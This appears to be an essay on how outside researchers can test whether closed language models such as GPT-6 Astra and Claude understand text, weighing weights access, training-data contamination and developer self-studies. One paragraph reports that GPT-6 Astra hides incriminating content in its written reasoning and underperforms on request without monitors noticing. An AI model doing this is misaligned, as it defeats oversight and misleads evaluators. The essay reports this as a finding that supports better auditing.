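Testing for understanding, as Queloz and Beckmann define it, means checking four things: whether the model contains a sound mechanism (presence), whether the given case activates it correctly (recruitment), whether it determines the output (control) and, for any claim beyond that case, which cases it covers (scope).

| What outsiders have | Presence | Recruitment | Control | Scope |
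|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Indirect evidence, from success on new kinds of problem | Very weak evidence, from how the model explains itself | Indirect evidence, from changing details of the question | Error rates on any questions, with familiar and new ones mixed together |
| Weights | Probes and interventions, with random networks for comparison | Direct tests on any prompt | Direct tests by intervention | Direct tests on many cases, with familiar and new ones still mixed together |
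| Weights and training data | The same tests, plus retraining without chosen examples | Direct tests on any prompt | Direct tests by intervention | Direct tests that separate familiar cases from new ones |
| The developer's published studies | The developer's results, with the baselines it chose | Results for the prompts it chose | Results for the interventions it chose | Usually a small selection of cases |

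Feucht and colleagues' study of how Llama adds months illustrates the table. Because they had the weights, they could find the neurons that do the adding (presence), see that questions about months use them (recruitment), and move the sum into another problem to get a predictable answer (control). They also found that the final answers became unreliable when the count passed December, which helps establish the scope.

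An outsider could compile a thorough record of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes by asking it the same kind of question about every month and every offset up to a thousand. A cluster of mistakes after December would be a clue, but it wouldn't show whether the model had added correctly first.

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer only partly fills this gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition after using a different one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. These adversarial tests don't show that the model disguises how it works out a date, but OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the model's reasoning. For now, only OpenAI can apply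 such techniques to GPT-6 Astra.

### From open models to closed ones

Researchers often study a model whose internals they can inspect and assume that closed models work in a similar way. How safe that assumption is depends on what they want to conclude.

Othello-GPT shows that a transformer *can* form a record of a situation when its only task is to predict tokens. One good example is enough to establish this, and it counts against the claim that GPT-6 Astra couldn't have such a record because of how it learned. Concluding that GPT-6 Astra does keep a record of who is in the kitchen also requires assuming that models with similar designs will find similar solutions to similar training problems. And a study of an open model can't show that GPT-6 Astra used its record for a particular answer, because whether a model uses its record can vary from prompt to prompt.

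There is decent evidence for the assumption. Schiffman found a shared solution in three tiny networks and a shared direction for singular and plural in six language models. Scott and colleagues' swaps between the senses of ambiguous words worked in three models. On the spider question, the Jacobian lens gives similar readings for Claude and an open-weight Google model. When several models show the same result for an ability that helps with nearly any text, such as telling apart the two meanings of "bank", it would be surprising if the leading closed models were different. The assumption is riskier for Llama's method for adding months, because Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and there are other ways to get the answer.

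The three taxi models are the best reason to doubt that closed models resemble open ones. All three had the same task, but only the one trained on random walks formed an accurate map. So what a network learns internally can depend heavily on its training data, and Wan and colleagues found that training data is one of the topics on which companies disclose least. The assumed resemblance therefore rests on facts about both kinds of model that outsiders can't check.

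Secrecy about a model's design is a smaller problem. Methods such as attribution graphs assume that information passes once through the layers, from first to last. If a company had added internal loops without disclosing them, a researcher who applied results from an ordinary transformer could miss much of the computation. The GPT-4 report at least confirms that GPT-4 was a transformer.

The common objection that closed models are much more capable than open ones has become less persuasive. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, and on one index from September 2026 the four models ranked just behind the closed leaders were all open. The gap is larger between those open models and the ones whose internal workings researchers have analyzed, such as GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and an 8-billion-weight Llama. That gap exists because big models cost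 more to run and each experiment on them takes longer, not because companies keep secrets. If researchers found the neurons Llama uses for addition, or similar ones, in a current open model with hundreds of billions of weights, the case for expecting them in GPT-6 Astra would be far stronger.

### Has the model seen the answer before?

A right answer is evidence of a mechanism only to the extent that memory can't explain it. Suppose that a model with a sound mechanism for some type of problem gets 90% of them right. A model without one gets 10% right when the problem is new to it, and 90% right when the answer was in its training data. If q is the chance that the answer was there, one right answer makes the mechanism more likely by a factor of

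0.9 / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))

When q is 0, the factor is 9, so the answer is strong evidence. The factor falls to 5 when q is 0.1 and to 1.8 when q is 0.5. When q is 1, meaning the answer was certainly in the training data, the factor is 1 and the answer is no evidence at all. The percentages are invented, but any such calculation needs a value for q, and only the developer can estimate it well. According to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports scores on.

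Checking training data for test questions would be difficult even for a well-intentioned developer. At 250 words a minute, day and night, a person would need about 57,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens, so developers have to rely on automatic searches. These easily find exact copies of a test question but are worse at finding a paraphrase, a translation, or the same puzzle about different people.

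Companies may also have a reason not to investigate closely what their models have memorised, because authors who sue over copyright can use memorised text as evidence. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of training sources would help these claimants as well as scientists.

Testers can work around the problem by writing new questions after the company stopped collecting data. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest date for GPT-6 Astra's data. That may be the most useful entry on its form for this purpose, because testers can tell that a question written in September wasn't in the data without searching it. An original proof of an old conjecture is more convincing evidence that the model didn't get its answer from the data.

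Another way is to invent a task so odd that no one would have written about it. Patel and Pavlick did this by rotating the colours so that familiar codes had unfamiliar names. The method relies on a guess about what people write, and synthetic data has made that guess less reliable. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 and other models to generate training examples, including for reasoning and for subjects where specialised data is scarce. Testers would look for unfamiliar tasks in those same areas. A company that wanted its model to handle unusual colour schemes could have generated a million examples, and outsiders would see only the model's good performance.

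A model trained on a million rotated colour schemes could still understand colour. Such training might well be a good way to teach it, just as the small network had to see many sums before it learned the rule for addition. But because the data is hidden, outsiders can't tell how far the ability extends beyond the examples, and so whether the model has learned a general procedure or memorised many cases. If they had the weights as well as the text, they could look for the procedure directly, and the data would matter less.

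### When the developer studies its own model

Anthropic can study Claude much better than any outsider can because its researchers have the weights, the training data, the record of what training rewarded, and earlier versions of the model. They could check whether the preeclampsia question resembled anything in the training text. Without Anthropic's own work, the public would know almost nothing about the internal workings of any leading commercial model.

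Even so, these studies need outside checks, partly because companies make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised its scores on a health benchmark 19 days later because it had set up the original evaluation wrongly. Anthropic corrected its card 16 days after publication because it had described a grading change that it hadn't made in the runs behind the published scores. Both companies disclosed these corrections. Similar errors in a study of Claude's activations could easily go undetected, because no one outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment.

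The choice of method is a bigger worry than careless mistakes, because a study without the right baselines can appear to show a mechanism that isn't there. A doubtful reader can add a missing baseline in an afternoon if the model is open, but has to ask the company to do it if the model is closed. Dehaene and Naccache did this with the J-space study, and Anthropic ran a new experiment in response, but few readers are invited to comment before publication.

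The company also decides what to publish. It has commercial reasons to prefer findings that make its model look intelligent, and perhaps legal reasons to avoid findings that make the model look as if it copies its training data. Anthropic has been fairly frank about how often its attribution graphs fail, but outsiders know the failure rate only because Anthropic chose to report it.

When a company releases its code, outsiders can test the method on open models, but they can't check the company's results for its own model. Checking those results requires independent researchers to work on the closed model, which is possible without publishing the weights. Outside organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test Claude models for dangerous abilities before release, and a similar arrangement could work for claims about mechanisms. The outside researchers would choose two hundred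 pairs of concepts and the random comparisons, and write down what should happen when the company swaps each pair. The company would then run the swaps on its own computers. This would meet most of the legitimate concerns about competition and safety, although the company would still have to be honest about which model it ran.

### What a complete specification would leave open

A sceptic can argue that transparency is irrelevant to whether a model understands text. If OpenAI published the number of layers in GPT-6 Astra, the details of every component and the full list of its data, readers would know how OpenAI made the model but not whether it understands what it writes. The design of a transformer has been public since 2017, and people have argued about whether transformers understand language ever since.

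The Pythia models are a good test of this argument because the research group EleutherAI published their weights, training data and code, along with copies saved throughout training. This full disclosure allowed Méloux and colleagues to compare a small Pythia model with random networks, but it remains unclear how much of a map of the world the model has learned.

So the argument is right about specifications. GPT-4's architecture is the most famous secret, but it is one of the least important for judging whether the model understands text. If OpenAI had published the number of layers in 2023, the debate about GPT-4's understanding would probably have been the same.

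But a specification can sometimes settle a narrower question. Block's machine is the extreme case, since anyone who read its design would see that it only looks up replies. For a real chatbot, it would help to know whether the product passes sums to a calculator or searches the web before it answers, because if it does, we might learn little about the network from a correct answer. Weights differ from a specification because researchers can experiment on them. Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of their network and found out how it adds, which they could not have learned from a written account of its design.

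The information people want disclosed also depends on their theory of understanding. Searle would learn nothing relevant from the release of every weight in Claude. Queloz and Beckmann would want the weights to look for sound circuitry. Coelho Mollo and Millière would need the company's training records too, including the instructions to the people who rated the answers.
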